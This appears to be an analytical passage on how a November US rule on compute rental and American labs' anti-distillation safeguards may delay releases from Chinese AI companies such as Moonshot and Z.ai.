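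Two American measures affected Chinese laboratories at about the same time. The rule of 19 November restricts how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil. In the formula for effective compute, the rule reduces the first factor and the limits on distillation reduce the second, since distillation raises capability without using more of a laboratory's own compute. Halving either factor causes a delay of about two and a half months, and halving both causes a delay of about five.

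Z.ai's missed release date is better evidence about distillation than about the rule. One of The Business Times' sources blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. A model due in November must have been in preparation for months before the rule took effect, and data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule could still have had some effect if suppliers pulled back in anticipation. The rule matters more for the second delay, from the end of the year into 2027, which has not happened yet.

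If each new model takes a fixed amount of compute, the forecast that the interval between Moonshot's models would double to twelve months implies that the company gets roughly half of its compute from abroad. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access to that compute, and the rule still allows each site to provide the equivalent of about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Moonshot could also use the remaining half to train a smaller model on schedule. By the calculation above, that model would be only two and a half months behind the planned one in capability.

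Moonshot has a partial way around the distillation crackdown too. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company had begun to distil models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If those models are nearly as useful for distillation as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the crackdown will do Moonshot little harm until Google and Meta take similar measures.

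The other cases are harder to attribute. DeepSeek's limits on free users concern inference, so the distillation crackdown cannot be the cause, but growing demand could explain them just as well as the rule does. EconoTimes blames Tencent's delay on chip restrictions in general, which include years of earlier controls. Rental prices give a hint of the rule's own effect. According to The Business Times, the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% from the end of October, to $7.19, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Departing Chinese customers would explain both changes, though a price can fall by 7% for many reasons.

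By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Most of the reported delays are forecasts, many from anonymous insiders, and Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. Negotiations could also change the rule, since Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States in December. Kimi K4 will be an early test, because Moonshot would release it around January 2027 if it kept to its usual six-month release cycle.
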